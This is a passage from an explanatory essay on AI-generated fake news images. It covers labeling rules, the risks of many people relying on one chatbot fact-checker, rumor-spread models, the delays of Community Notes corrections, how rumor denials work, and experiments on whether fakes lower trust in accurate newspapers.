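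When labels are this patchy, a missing label is only weak evidence that a picture is real. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pictures are fake, and the platform labels 33 of them and none of the real ones. Of the 967 pictures without a label, 67 are fake, so finding no label should lower the resident's estimate that a picture is fake only from 10 percent to about 7 percent. A missing camera record is equally weak evidence that a picture is fake, because a genuine video of the transformer loses its record if a resident sends it to the newspaper through a messaging app that discards such records.

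The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide image generators to mark their output in a form that machines can read, and requires those who publish deepfakes to disclose them. It exempts some routine edits and has looser rules for obvious art and satire. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for these duties. The law should make marks more common on pictures from the large commercial services, but someone who fabricates a ship fire with a downloaded model, or removes the mark afterward, is unlikely to comply.

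More complete labeling could also mislead people about unlabeled content. LeeYouk and Karahalios cite an experiment in which labels reduced belief in false claims illustrated with AI images, but made people more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures. Participants also became more skeptical of true claims accompanied by labeled AI images. They seem to have treated a label about how a picture was made as a judgment of whether the claim beside it was true.

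### A thousand people and one checker

Whether many people use the same tool matters as much as how accurate the tool is. Suppose each person in the harbour town checks the picture independently and has a 70 percent chance of being right. The majority is far more reliable than any one person, because individual mistakes are usually outvoted. If everyone instead gets the same answer from one chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time, the majority is also right only 70 percent of the time.

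| People checking | Majority right, independent checks | Majority right, one shared answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 70% |
| 11 | 92% | 70% |
| 101 | More than 99.99% | 70% |
| 1,001 | Practically 100% | 70% |

Suppose a thousand people in a town check news pictures, and each person is right about 70% of the time, whether they check independently or all ask the same chatbot. Either way, an average of about 300 people are wrong per picture. When people check independently, the 700 who are right can correct the other 300. That correction is lost if they all rely on the chatbot, because everyone is wrong about the same three pictures in ten. A newspaper that reports one of those pictures accurately then contradicts a whole town that believes it has checked.

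When the chatbot is wrong, everyone who relied on it is wrong too, while 70 percent of the people who checked for themselves are right. So if 29 percent or more of the town asks the chatbot, most of the town will be wrong whenever the chatbot is.

A chatbot does not give everyone the same answer. Grok changed its answer about Mariam Dawwas and then changed it back, and the Tow Center found that a chatbot could call a downloaded photograph fake and a screenshot of it real. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, which put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots over ten weeks, found many reliable answers but also some inconsistent ones. Random errors of this kind partly cancel out when many people ask, but errors caused by a missing source do not, because the source is missing for every user.

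Asking a second company's chatbot gives some protection against wrong answers. Renault and colleagues found that Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts both had rated and directly contradicted each other on 13.6 percent. A user who gets two opposite answers at least knows that the matter is unsettled. But different chatbots often make the same mistake. Full Fact lists 33 errors that chatbots made before it published its checks. In 12 of them, models from at least two companies gave the same wrong answer.

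Shared checkers such as Grok may also be replacing the separate judgments of people who contribute to Community Notes on X. A working paper by Zhou and Hou, described in Indicator's *Grok, is this true?*, found that Community Notes requests, contributors, notes and ratings all fell below their earlier trend in the three months after Grok arrived on X. Other changes at X could have contributed, since the comparison relies on a projection of what would have happened without Grok.

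### When a shared checker still helps

The thousand independent investigators are an idealization, because people in the harbour town look at the same convincing picture and talk to each other, so they share mistakes. When a fake is good enough to fool most people, adding more people also makes the majority less reliable. If 1,001 people judge independently and each has only a 45 percent chance of being right, the majority is wrong more than 99.9 percent of the time. A chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time would be far more reliable than that majority.

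Without chatbots, people would often do a quick web search or not check at all, and the chatbots did better than the search engines in NPR's test. Renault and colleagues also ran an experiment with 1,592 Americans, and chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. But when participants knew that the answer came from Grok, their response depended on their political party, which limits Grok's ability to settle disputes between people of different parties.

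Chatbots help most when they pass on good work by others. During the 2026 war with Iran, Grok missed some manipulated images, but in other cases it answered accurately and cited professional fact-checkers, including Factnameh, according to ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026). Researchers at Stanford and other institutions tested 15 language models on more than 6,000 political claims. The models struggled to predict fact-checkers' ratings, but supplying selected evidence helped, according to Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help*. Whether a chatbot gives everyone who asks the right answer can therefore depend on whether a single check has been published.

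This is a problem for an accurate newspaper whose readers already suspect it. If the harbour newspaper is the only outlet with a reporter on the quay, the chatbot's correct answer probably comes from the newspaper's own article. That answer is a convenient summary for a reader who trusts the newspaper, but a suspicious reader who notices the source is only getting the same report again. One who doesn't notice may mistake it for independent confirmation. A second opinion has to come from another outlet's own reporting, as the second newspaper's denial did in the earlier example.

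## Corrections: whom they reach and what makes a denial work

A chatbot can relay the harbour newspaper's correct report only to people who ask. Everyone else has to come across the correction as they did the picture, through neighbors and social media, and usually hours later. Some will see only the picture. Mathematicians have estimated how many people a rumor reaches since the 1960s, and the same method can be used to estimate roughly how many people a late correction misses.

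### How far a rumor travels

Daryl Daley and David Kendall proposed a model that divides a population into three groups. Ignorants have not heard the rumor, spreaders are telling it to others, and stiflers know it but have stopped telling it. In the model, as described in *The maximum proportion of spreaders in stochastic rumor models* (Lebensztayn and Rodriguez, 2025), people meet in pairs at random. An ignorant who meets a spreader becomes a spreader. A spreader who meets a stifler realizes that the rumor is old news and becomes a stifler. When two spreaders meet, both become stiflers.

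In a large town, let x be the share of people who are ignorant and y the share who are spreaders. When a spreader meets someone, the other person is an ignorant with probability x, and the town then has one ignorant fewer and one spreader more. With probability 1 − x the other person already knows, and the spreader gives up. So for every such meeting, the number of ignorants changes by −x on average, and the number of spreaders by x − (1 − x), or 2x − 1. Dividing the second change by the first gives

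dy/dx = −(2x − 1)/x = −2 + 1/x

At the start almost everyone is ignorant and almost nobody is spreading the rumor, so x = 1 and y = 0. Integrating from there gives

y = 2(1 − x) + ln x

The rumor ends when nobody is spreading it any more. Setting y to 0 gives

x = exp(−2(1 − x))

One solution, x = 1, means the rumor never started. The other, x ≈ 0.203, means about 20 percent of the town never hears it. The number of spreaders peaks at about 31 percent of the population, when half the town has heard the rumor.

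The rumor stops spreading because spreaders keep meeting people who already know it, even though about 20.3 percent of the town hasn't heard it. *On the behaviour of a rumour process with random stifling* (2010) credits Sudbury with the first rigorous proof of this figure, for a close variant in which only the person who starts the conversation stops spreading the rumor.

### A correction that arrives late

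Suppose a platform attaches a correction to the picture of the burning ship, and everyone who sees the picture from then on is half as likely to share it. *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect on X, where posts gained 46 percent fewer reposts once a correction appeared under them.

Let c be the share of the town that has not seen the picture when the correction appears. After that, each meeting with an ignorant adds only half a spreader on average, so the number of spreaders changes by 0.5x − (1 − x), or 1.5x − 1. The same steps as before show that the rumor ends when

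ln x = −2(1 − c) − 1.5(c − x)

| Share of the town that had seen the picture when the correction appeared | Saw it only without the correction | Saw it with the correction | Never saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 58% | 42% |
| 10% | 10% | 53% | 37% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 64% | 64% | 13% | 23% |
| No correction | 80% | 0% | 20% |

An immediate correction keeps the picture from 22 percent of the town and reaches everyone else. The row for 64 percent is closer to what happens on X. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025) reviews research in which a correction took 15 hours on average to appear, and by then a post had typically reached 80 percent of its audience. An uncorrected picture would reach 80 percent of the town, and 80 percent of that audience is 64 percent of the town. In that row, 83 percent of the people who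 see the picture never see the correction.

The newspaper's article spreads separately from the picture. If it spreads by the same rules as the rumor, and hearing one doesn't change the chance of hearing the other, a fifth of the people who heard the rumor, or 16 percent of the town, miss the correction. If people are half as likely to pass on the correction as the rumor, because "no ship burned" is a dull story, 33 percent of the town hears only the rumor.

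In this version, a delay makes people believe in the fire for longer but doesn't change the final numbers, because nobody in the model loses interest. Real people do lose interest, and the two audiences probably differ, since someone who gets her news from the account that posted the ship image may never see the newspaper's posts. Both effects would leave more people with only the rumor.

### Feeds and silent viewers

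The model assumes that people meet at random and that everyone who hears the rumor tells others at least until they meet someone who knows, but neither assumption holds on social media.

Most people who see a post don't repost it. In the data Slaughter and colleagues collected in 2023, the average misleading post would have had about 2.89 million views and 2,234 reposts without a correction, or about one repost for every 1,300 views. Viewers who keep a fake picture to themselves don't spread it, but they also don't show it to anyone who could tell them it is fake.

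Platforms also choose what people see. ISD's *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) describes two networks of about 20 accounts each that together drew more than a billion views on X in the first month of the Iran war. One network's accounts had just under a million followers combined, but their posts drew more than 772 million views. ISD's analysts kept finding the networks' posts in X's algorithmic "For You" feed. The networks may have inflated some of their figures, and the billion views include posts with no AI-generated content. A feed like this can keep showing a picture to new people after others have stopped sharing it.

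The effect on the 20 percent who never hear the correction is hard to predict. A feed that favors popular posts could reduce their number, while one that sorts people by taste could keep the correction from reaching whole groups.

### How far AI-generated fakes travel

Among posts that users have flagged as misleading, those with AI-generated content spread somewhat further than the rest. In *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media*, Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs (2025) examined 82,076 posts on X from January 2023 to January 2025 that carried a published correction. About 7 percent contained AI-generated content. After adjusting for topic, media type, account size and other differences, the researchers found that these posts received about 16 percent more reposts, 19 percent more likes and 12 percent more views than the others.

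This advantage is modest, and it may be weak evidence about emergencies, because entertainment was the subject of 19 percent of the AI-generated posts but only 10 percent of the others. The researchers also found that most of the AI-generated posts were hard to believe. This does not necessarily conflict with Pezzo and Beckstead's finding that people mostly pass on what they believe, because a language model made the ratings after the researchers had told it that every post was misleading, and people share funny pictures for reasons other than belief. The sample also leaves out any fake that was good enough to escape correction.

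*The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) uses a larger collection that runs to January 2026. It counts a post as viral if its likes, reposts and replies put it in the top 1 percent for its month. AI-generated images were 1.56 times as common among viral posts as among flagged image posts in general, and AI-generated videos 1.25 times. People mostly liked these posts instead of reposting or arguing about them, while real pictures with false captions provoked more discussion. False captions were also far more common, making up 60 percent of flagged images and 76 percent of flagged videos.

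These averages can hide cases where a false video spreads widely before it is corrected. During the Iran war in 2026, a video seemed to show the Burj Khalifa, the skyscraper in Dubai, collapsing in a cloud of dust. Arab News reports that it had more than 12 million views by the time users' corrections had debunked it. One person can watch a clip several times, but even a quarter of that number is close to the population of Dubai.

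Another fake video showed the tower in flames. Arab News' *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown* reports that Nikita Bier, an X executive, asked the paying user who posted it to label it as AI-generated, and the user ignored him. The post stayed up and passed 2 million views. Paying users can earn money from engagement, so this one had a reason not to label the video.

*FAKE Video Shows Burj Khalifa On Fire Amid US Attack On Iran* (Tereszcuk, 2026) found that Iran's retaliation did cause explosions near the tower, although nothing hit the building itself. A viewer who had read accurate reports of the explosions would have found the fake video more plausible than one who had read nothing. Several European public broadcasters debunked false pictures of the war, and Eurovision News Spotlight's *AI on the frontlines* lists a Flemish report stating that the Burj Khalifa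 was not hit. It is unknown how many of the 12 million views came from people who later saw such a report.

### Why corrections on X take hours

On Community Notes, X's correction system, volunteers write notes about posts and other volunteers rate them. X publishes a note only if enough raters who have usually disagreed in the past find it helpful. This makes it harder for one political side to take over the system, but most notes never appear and the rest are slow. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (Razuvayevskaya, Tayebi and colleagues, 2025) found that only 11.5 percent of 1.8 million notes reached the agreement needed for publication, and that those appeared an average of 65.7 hours after the post. A few very late notes can greatly raise an average, so the 15 hours in Mohammadi and colleagues' review is probably closer to the typical delay.

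Chrysidis and colleagues report that the first note on an AI-generated image takes a median of 11.7 hours to appear, compared with 9.4 hours for a real image with a false caption. Once a video has a note, however, raters reach a verdict more often if the video is AI-generated (36 percent, compared with about 30 percent for other videos), because it is easier to agree that a video is fake than that a caption is misleading.

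For misleading health posts, *Better with Experience* (2026) reports a median of six to seven hours before anyone wrote a note and another six to seven before raters reached a verdict, so software that drafted notes instantly would remove only about half of the delay.

A war or disaster makes this harder because a company can assign its own staff to an emergency but can't assign volunteers. According to Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran*, 7 to 8 percent of the notes written on X in early 2026 mentioned AI, up from 1.5 percent around the 2024 US election. The share of all notes that raters judged helpful fell over the same period.

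The delay before a note appears matters a great deal. Slaughter and colleagues compared posts that received a note with a weighted average of similar posts that did not, and sorted the results by that delay.

| Time from post to note | Reduction in reposts after the note | Reduction over the post's whole life |
|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 50% | 25% |
| 12–23 hours | 44% | 12% |
| 23–47 hours | 39% | 4% |
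| More than 47 hours | 6% | 0.1% |

Across all posts, notes reduced total reposts by 11.6 percent and total views by only 5.5 percent. Notes that took more than 47 hours to appear were associated with slightly more views than expected, perhaps because they drew attention to posts that people had forgotten. Volunteers may also agree fastest on the most obvious fakes, so speed alone may not explain the differences.

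These figures come from the spring of 2023. X has since sped up the system, which now automatically copies a note to other posts with the same image. That should help when many people upload the same fake, although a cropped or mirrored copy, like the one in Minneapolis, might not get the note.

Other users object much sooner. In *Fact-Checking Comments Precede Community Notes to Misleading Posts on X* (2025), the first reply disputing a misleading post appeared after a median of six minutes. But 79 percent of posts that nobody had flagged also received such a reply within two hours, so a resident who sees "this is fake" under the newspaper's own photograph of the transformer learns almost nothing from it.

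Published notes also do not seem to reduce later misleading posts by the users they correct. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compared 29,049 posts that carried a published note with 28,886 similar posts whose notes X never displayed.

### What makes a denial believable

People who see a correction still have to believe it. Psychologists have tested denials mainly with rumors about companies and other organizations. Bordia, Difonzo and Schulz (2000) studied a rumor that an organization was about to close, in *Source characteristics in denying rumors of organizational closure*. A denial reduced belief and anxiety more when people thought its source was honest. The source's knowledge and status made no difference overall, but the denial reduced belief most when a source who seemed honest also had knowledge and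 status.

The port authority in the harbour town probably knows most about what exploded, but it also has the most obvious reason to hide a ship fire. Based on these results, it should not issue the denial alone. A fire officer whom residents consider honest might be more convincing, even if lower in rank. DiFonzo's *Rumors* adds that denials from trusted third parties are effective.

Organizations that can't yet answer a rumor often say "no comment". In one experiment that DiFonzo describes, people heard negative rumors about a food manufacturer, and some then read a no-comment statement. Their uncertainty and suspicion rose as much as if they had heard only the rumors.

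In the first hour after the blast, the newspaper can't honestly deny the fire because it doesn't know what happened. It can still say more than "no comment", for instance that a reporter is on her way to the quay and that the next update will come at eleven. That would give residents a reason to wait. The experiments did not test this kind of holding statement, though the students who spent 90 minutes in lockdown without an update would probably have welcomed one.

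According to DiFonzo, an effective denial also explains why it is being issued, because a reader who has not heard the rumor may wonder why anyone is denying it. DiFonzo's example is a company stating that a competitor is spreading malicious rumors. A newspaper could write that readers have sent it a picture of a burning ship and that some families have left their homes because of it. DiFonzo adds that an effective denial gives people something to do, such as calling a number if they smell smoke, so that they feel less powerless.

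Mohammadi and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kankham and Hou, which found that Community Notes worked best against rumors of things people hoped for, while links to related news articles worked better against rumors of things they feared. The ship fire rumor is of the second kind.

Evidence that readers can check for themselves may matter as much as who issues the denial. In October 2026, fake videos showed the Eiffel Tower burning and collapsing during protests in Paris. Lead Stories' *Eiffel Tower Did NOT Burn, Fall Down During October 2026 Protests* (2026) pointed out that webcams were streaming the undamaged tower live. A reader who trusts no journalist can still look at the webcams, and it would be hard to fake all of them at once.

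A month later, after a Houthi attack on Riyadh, a video appeared to show damage to the PIF Tower there. Two days after the attack, Lead Stories published *FAKE PIF Tower Video Does NOT Show Real Damage From Houthi Attack* (2026), which relied on two online tools and on the video's absence from established news organizations' coverage of the attack. That absence is good evidence for readers who trust those organizations, but readers who think they are covering up the damage would expect it. For the harbour newspaper, a live camera on the quay would probably convince more doubters than a second article.

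### Rumor clinics and telephone lines

A denial has to mention the rumor, and people who hear a rumor repeatedly become more likely to believe it. DiFonzo describes a Wall Street stockbroker who came to believe a false story about the death of a White House aide only because he had heard it several times. But denials lowered belief overall in the experiments, so their benefit seems to outweigh the harm of repeating the rumor.

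The newspapers that ran rumor clinics during the Second World War took this risk deliberately. The *Boston Herald*'s clinic printed rumors and explained why they were false, and other newspapers copied the idea. Their effect on the public is unclear. People who chose to read the column were probably already curious about whether the rumors were true. DiFonzo notes that opponents of the Roosevelt administration were readier to believe wartime rumors about government waste and special privilege. A clinic that refuted such a rumor with the government's own figures would have had the least effect on those opponents.

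In the 1960s American cities tried a different method. Chicago opened a rumor control center in July 1967, with ten telephone lines, a large map of the city, and direct lines to the police and the mayor's office. Residents who heard a rumor that suggested rising tension could call and ask about it. By the end of the decade about a hundred cities had such centers. Manuel Salinas, a federal mediator who worked with them, later gave the example of a caller who had heard that fifty cars were coming down the highway. The staff would find out whether it was true and tell the caller.

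Unlike a newspaper column, these centers could answer the caller's question at the moment it came up. But they reached only people who were unsure enough to call. A resident who was certain about the fifty cars had no reason to call, and one who feared the police had little reason to trust a center with a direct line to them. Bertram Levine, who wrote a history of the federal agency that helped set up the centers, credited them with a vital role in limiting chaos. But cities usually opened them alongside other measures, such as extra mediators, and did not leave similar places without a center for comparison.

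Some places kept their centers separate from city hall. Churches ran Seattle's center, which opened in 1968 and closed in 1973. Divinity students at Yale staffed one for a large protest in New Haven in 1970, working closely with the police and other local sources. More recently, US agencies have published rumor control web pages about hurricanes, the 2020 election and COVID-19. A web page can serve far more people than ten telephone lines, but it can answer a question only if someone has already written the answer.

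### Do findings about companies apply to newspapers?

A company that denies a rumor about itself has an obvious motive to lie. The harbour newspaper has no ship or cargo at stake, so its denial of the fire is more like one from the trusted third party in the experiments than one from the accused company. By this comparison, newspapers' denials of rumors should work better than companies' denials.

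The newspaper loses this advantage when the rumor changes to include it. Once residents say that the editor is protecting the port, the newspaper is denying a rumor about itself and needs a third party to deny it too, such as a rival newspaper or a dockworkers' union. The *Star Tribune* was in this position when it said that the ICE agent had no known affiliation with the paper.

Three other differences make the findings harder to apply. The experiments tested rumors in words, but a denial of a picture has to explain what the reader saw. The experiments also compared sources that people already considered more or less honest, whereas the picture puts the newspaper's own honesty in dispute. And the participants read the denial because a researcher gave it to them. An employee whose job is at stake will probably read a memo from her boss, but a reader who suspects a newspaper can stop reading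 it.

The advice to explain the reason for issuing a denial and what people can do seems most likely to carry over to newspapers, because it doesn't depend on who is speaking. Honesty is harder for a newspaper to use as a tactic because a record of honesty takes years to build, but its editors can publish how they know that no ship burned and correct their own mistakes in public.

### Warnings that also lower belief in true news

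Corrections and lessons about fake news can make people doubt accurate reports. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) describes three experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. The experiments were planned in 2022, when AI-generated news pictures were still rare. Participants saw realistic social media posts that contained a fact-check, tips on media literacy, or news coverage of misinformation. A control group saw none of these. Everyone then rated the accuracy of several true and false claims.

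Almost all the posts lowered belief in false claims, but in the United States and Poland they also lowered belief in true ones. The effects in Hong Kong were in the same direction but mostly too small to distinguish from chance. Rewritten versions of each post that were meant to be better, for instance by checking a claim without blaming the politician who made it, did no better than the usual kind.

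Warnings may make readers more skeptical without making them better at telling true from false. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience to fake* cites experiments in which researchers made participants suspicious of the people sending them messages. Those participants caught more of the false messages but also rejected more of the true ones.

When Hoes and colleagues questioned the American participants in their experiments again a week later, both the doubt about true claims and the improvement in judging false ones had disappeared. Most of the posts left trust in journalists and other institutions unchanged.

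Later research partly supports the worry. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism of Both Inaccurate and Accurate* found that brief tips on cancer news made American adults more doubtful of both accurate and inaccurate stories. Yet similar tips had helped people in several countries tell accurate political news from inaccurate, and the improvement lasted for weeks. People may find it harder to apply general advice to medical claims because they have little medical knowledge to check them against.

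*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that general skepticism may also result partly from how researchers test these lessons. If most of the items in a test are false, participants have good reason to become stricter. The statement also cites a meta-analysis in which lessons that prepare people for manipulation improved their overall ability to tell true from false.

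The content of a lesson also matters. Hoes and colleagues tried tips on spotting bias and recognizing balanced news organizations, and these did no better than tips on spotting fakes. Sacha Altay and colleagues had more success with tips that told Americans how to recognize reliable news, which raised participants' acceptance of true news and their trust in traditional media. Tips that combined this advice with warnings about false news raised acceptance of true stories and lowered acceptance of false ones.

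## Whether trust in accurate outlets falls

Most experiments measure trust by asking people a question soon after showing them something. The harbour newspaper would also want to know whether worried readers keep visiting its website and paying for it. The best evidence on that comes from an experiment a German newspaper ran on its own readers.

### A picture quiz at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*

In *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption*, Campante, Durante and colleagues (2025) tested how readers react when they find out that they can't recognize AI images. They used a short quiz offered by the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, the largest German newspaper apart from the tabloids, with about 285,000 online subscribers in 2024. In late February and early March 2025, the newspaper invited subscribers by email, and 1 percent of its website visitors by pop-up window, to take the quiz. The trial's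 registration, *AI Misinformation and Trust in News* (2025), last updated the day before the quiz began, left open whether trust would rise or fall.

The quiz had 17,199 participants, 94 percent of them subscribers. The researchers randomly assigned about half to see three pairs of pictures, each pairing a real photograph with an AI-generated one, and asked which was AI. The rest, the control group, saw only real photographs and had to name the country where each was taken. The AI group got 28 percent of its answers right, about what people would get by guessing among the four options. The control group got 88 percent right.

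Concern about disinformation was 0.3 standard deviations higher in the AI group than in the control group. That is about a fifth of a point on a scale from 0 to 6, and the average was already 5.6, so concern had little room to rise. Combined trust in news outlets and platforms was 0.1 standard deviations lower. A later presentation of the results by Campante and colleagues (2026) breaks this down by outlet, with trust apparently scored from 0 to 3.

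| Outlet or platform | Average trust, control group | Change in the AI group | Change as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Süddeutsche Zeitung* | 2.91 | −0.019 | −0.7% |
| ARD and ZDF (public broadcasters) | 2.80 | −0.023 | −0.8% |
| *Bild* (tabloid) | 0.82 | −0.049 | −6% |
| Instagram | 0.76 | −0.047 | −6% |
| TikTok | 0.26 | −0.020 | −8% |
| X | 0.25 | −0.031 | −12% |

So the quiz very slightly lowered trust in a newspaper that had done nothing wrong. The drop is the same as if about one reader in fifty had lowered their rating by one point and the rest had kept theirs. Trust in the sources these readers already doubted fell by a much larger proportion, but among the readers whose visits the researchers could track, the drops for X and TikTok were too small to distinguish from chance.

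### Less trust, more reading

The researchers could track about 6,000 participants on the newspaper's website. In the three days after the quiz, the AI group's daily visits rose 2.5 percent relative to the control group's. The extra visits did not come through social media, and these readers did not open more articles about AI. By days 16 to 20, the difference was under 1 percent and no longer statistically significant.

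After five months, about 4 percent of the control group had canceled their subscriptions, compared with about 3 percent of the AI group. Retention was 1.1 percent higher in the AI group, and the cancellation rate was almost a third lower. With about 3,000 people in each group, the difference was about 35 subscriptions. The margin of error for the gain in retention runs from about 0.3 to about 2 percentage points. Campante and colleagues estimate the extra revenue at €456,000 a year.

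They explain the results with a model in which readers want accurate information and choose outlets by how far their reports tend to be from the truth. Fakes make every source less accurate, but a careful newspaper can filter some of them out. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a newspaper's typical error is 1 and a social media feed's is 4. Fakes add 2 to the feed's error but only 0.5 to the newspaper's, because its editors catch most of them. The newspaper's error is now 1.5, so readers are right to trust it a little less. But the feed's error is now 6, so the newspaper's advantage has grown from 3 to 4.5. If the editors caught nothing, the newspaper's error would rise to 3 and its advantage would stay at 3.

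On this account, asking people how much they trust a newspaper can be a misleading way to measure how much they value it. A resident may trust the harbour newspaper slightly less than she did last year and still turn to it sooner after a blast, because her trust in other sources has fallen much more.

It is unclear why the gap in subscriptions kept growing, from 0.4 points after two months to 1.2 after five, long after the extra visits had faded. A second survey in February 2026, with a different sample of 1,683 people, found no effect on concern or on trust in any outlet. If a quiz of about four minutes kept people subscribing for months, it probably didn't do so by keeping them worried. Perhaps some readers decided in the first week that the newspaper was worth the money and didn't reconsider. Alternatively, the true effect on subscriptions may be nearer the bottom of the range.

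The larger problem is that the result may not apply to the harbour. Almost everyone in the experiment already paid for the newspaper, and they rated their trust in it at 2.9 out of 3. Visits rose among heavy readers but not among light readers. Only 1,004 people were not subscribers, so the experiment could have missed a drop in their trust twice as large as the one among all quiz-takers.

The quiz also never showed readers a picture that contradicted the newspaper's reporting. It taught them that pictures are weak evidence, and in the updating model a reader who gives a fake less weight ends up with slightly more trust in the newspaper that denies it. The harbour resident, who has had no such lesson, thinks the picture is real and the newspaper is wrong. No field experiment has followed readers in her position.

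### Reading about a press that got it wrong

Rasul, Calabrese and colleagues (2025), in *It's All Fake News!*, came closer to that position by telling people that news outlets had been wrong. In December 2024 they gave American adults a short story about a health crisis in a fictional city called Greenfield. Depending on the version, newspapers and television had spread false information by mistake, spread it on purpose, or reported accurately. Parallel versions were about social media. A control group read about Greenfield's harvest festival. Participants then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how often they would use various news sources in the coming week.

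| What the story was about | Intended use of newspapers and television | Intended use of AI for news |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional media reported accurately | 3.50 | 2.57 |
| Traditional media made a mistake | 3.05 | 2.65 |
| Traditional media lied | 3.14 | 2.75 |
| A harvest festival | 3.18 | 3.11 |

People who read that the media had erred or lied planned to use newspapers and television less than people who read that the media had been accurate. But their plans did not differ significantly from those of people who had read about the festival. The gap could therefore be due as much to the story about accurate reporting as to the stories about errors and lies. That would be encouraging for accurate outlets, because it would mean that telling people about a time when reporters got something right makes them more willing to read the news.

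Rasul and colleagues expected people who had lost trust in the press to turn to chatbots, but those people did not. The researchers suggest that cynicism about one source spreads to the others. Their figures make this doubtful, because people who had read that the traditional media were accurate were no more interested in using AI for news than people who had read that the media had erred or lied. Reading any story about news in a health crisis, whether it praised or criticized the media, seems to have made AI less appealing than reading a story about a festival did.

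The study also dropped 201 of its 838 participants, leaving 637, because they could not recall which kind of media the story was about or the name of the town. Dropping people after they have read different stories can make groups that started out alike differ, which matters when effects are small. The study also relied on what participants said they intended to do in the next week. In Munich, where the researchers could see what people did, readers said they trusted the newspaper less but then visited it more.

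### What the trust polls can detect

National polls are the most common evidence that trust in the news is collapsing. According to Axios' *Media trust hits new low across the political spectrum* (2025), 28 percent of Americans told Gallup in 2025 that they had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in the mass media, the lowest figure on record. In 1972 it was 68 percent.

Trust in the media then rose by 5 points, to a third of Americans, mainly because of a sharp increase among Republicans (Saad, 2026, *U.S. Media Trust*). *Republicans' trust in media makes sharp comeback* (Fischer, 2026) reports that Republicans' trust rose from 8 to 22 percent in a year, while Democrats' trust stayed almost the same, at 50 percent. If Republicans make up about 30 percent of adults, their change alone accounts for about 4 of the 5 points. The Pew Research Center, which asks about national and local news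 organizations instead of "the mass media," found a broader recovery, with gains in every party and age group, while trust in social media hardly changed (Eddy, 2026, *Americans' Trust in Information From News Organizations Has Risen*).

Neither the long fall in trust nor the recent rise is strong evidence about the effect of synthetic images. Most of the fall happened before anyone could generate a convincing photograph, and Gallup's figure had already dropped from 68 percent to 55 percent by the late 1990s. The rise came in the year of the Minneapolis shooting and the Iran war, when fakes were more common and more realistic than ever. If the record low in 2025 were attributed to AI, the recovery in 2026 would have to be as well. Politics seems a much likelier explanation for a 14-point jump among Republicans in a single year.

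Americans have also lost confidence in institutions that have nothing to do with news pictures. *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* (Saad, 2026) reports that average confidence in national institutions has been below 30 percent for five years in a row. The causes probably affect confidence in newspapers too.

Even if fakes did damage trust, a national poll would probably miss it. Suppose a fake reaches a tenth of adults and lowers the share of them who trust the media by 5 points. The national figure then falls by half a point, but the margin of error for the difference between two polls of 1,000 people is about 4 points. To lower the national figure by 4 points, the fake would have to lower trust among the people who saw it by 40 points.

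Gallup's question is also about "the mass media" as a whole, so someone who distrusts a cable channel but trusts the local newspaper has to give one answer for both. Columbia Journalism Review's *The trust trap* argues that trust was never a good measure of journalism's quality. That fits O'Neill's point that people ought to trust sources that deserve it. If an outlet publishes something false, readers should trust it less, and their doubt shouldn't be counted as a problem in a poll.

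### When suspicion is earned

Some altered pictures come from sources the public is supposed to be able to trust. In January 2026 the White House posted an altered photograph of a woman whom federal agents had arrested over a protest at a Minnesota church. It made her appear to be sobbing, but the homeland security secretary had already posted a version in which she looked composed. News organizations have also published altered pictures. In January 2024 Australia's Nine News broadcast a picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian parliament, that had been altered to enlarge her breasts and bare her midriff. The network apologized and blamed an automated tool in Photoshop.

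A person who remembers these cases has a reason to doubt the next official photograph, and it would be odd to call her doubt a failure of media literacy. This is a problem for accurate newspapers because they have to quote officials. When the harbour newspaper reports that no ship burned, it probably relies partly on the port authority, so a reader who no longer believes official pictures may doubt the newspaper too.

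Newsrooms' open use of AI could also reduce trust in them. *Breaking the News?*, a literature review, lists declining audience trust among four ways in which newsrooms' use of generative AI could weaken their defenses against disinformation. The Reuters Institute surveyed people in nine countries for its *Generative AI and News Report 2026*. In *AI is becoming an information gateway*, Simon (2026) reports that 24 percent of them had seen content labeled as made with AI in the past week, and that audiences still don't want AI making their news.

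In the British experiment by Adena and colleagues, people who believed a picture was AI-generated thought less of the outlet. The results also suggest that outlets can do only a little to prevent this. Participants read an article from *The Conversation* about protests in California, with either a news agency's photograph or a nearly identical AI image. When the real photograph carried no credit, 47 percent said it was AI-generated, compared with 43 percent when the agency's credit was printed underneath. For the AI image, the figures were 46 percent without a label and 52 percent with one. Readers' suspicion therefore had little to do with where the picture came from or what the caption said.

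Across the four versions, the share of readers who asked for the outlet's newsletter stayed between 36.5 and 39.3 percent, so on average AI pictures did not reduce demand for the newsletter. Adena and colleagues report that AI pictures raised demand by about 10 points among people who misjudged the picture's origin and lowered it by about as much among those who judged correctly. Among people who misjudged, those shown an AI image thought it was real and those shown a real photograph thought it was AI, so the 10-point increase compares people who believed they saw a photograph with people who believed they did not. It is not evidence that undetected AI images attract readers. Among people who held the same belief about the picture, its actual origin made no systematic difference.

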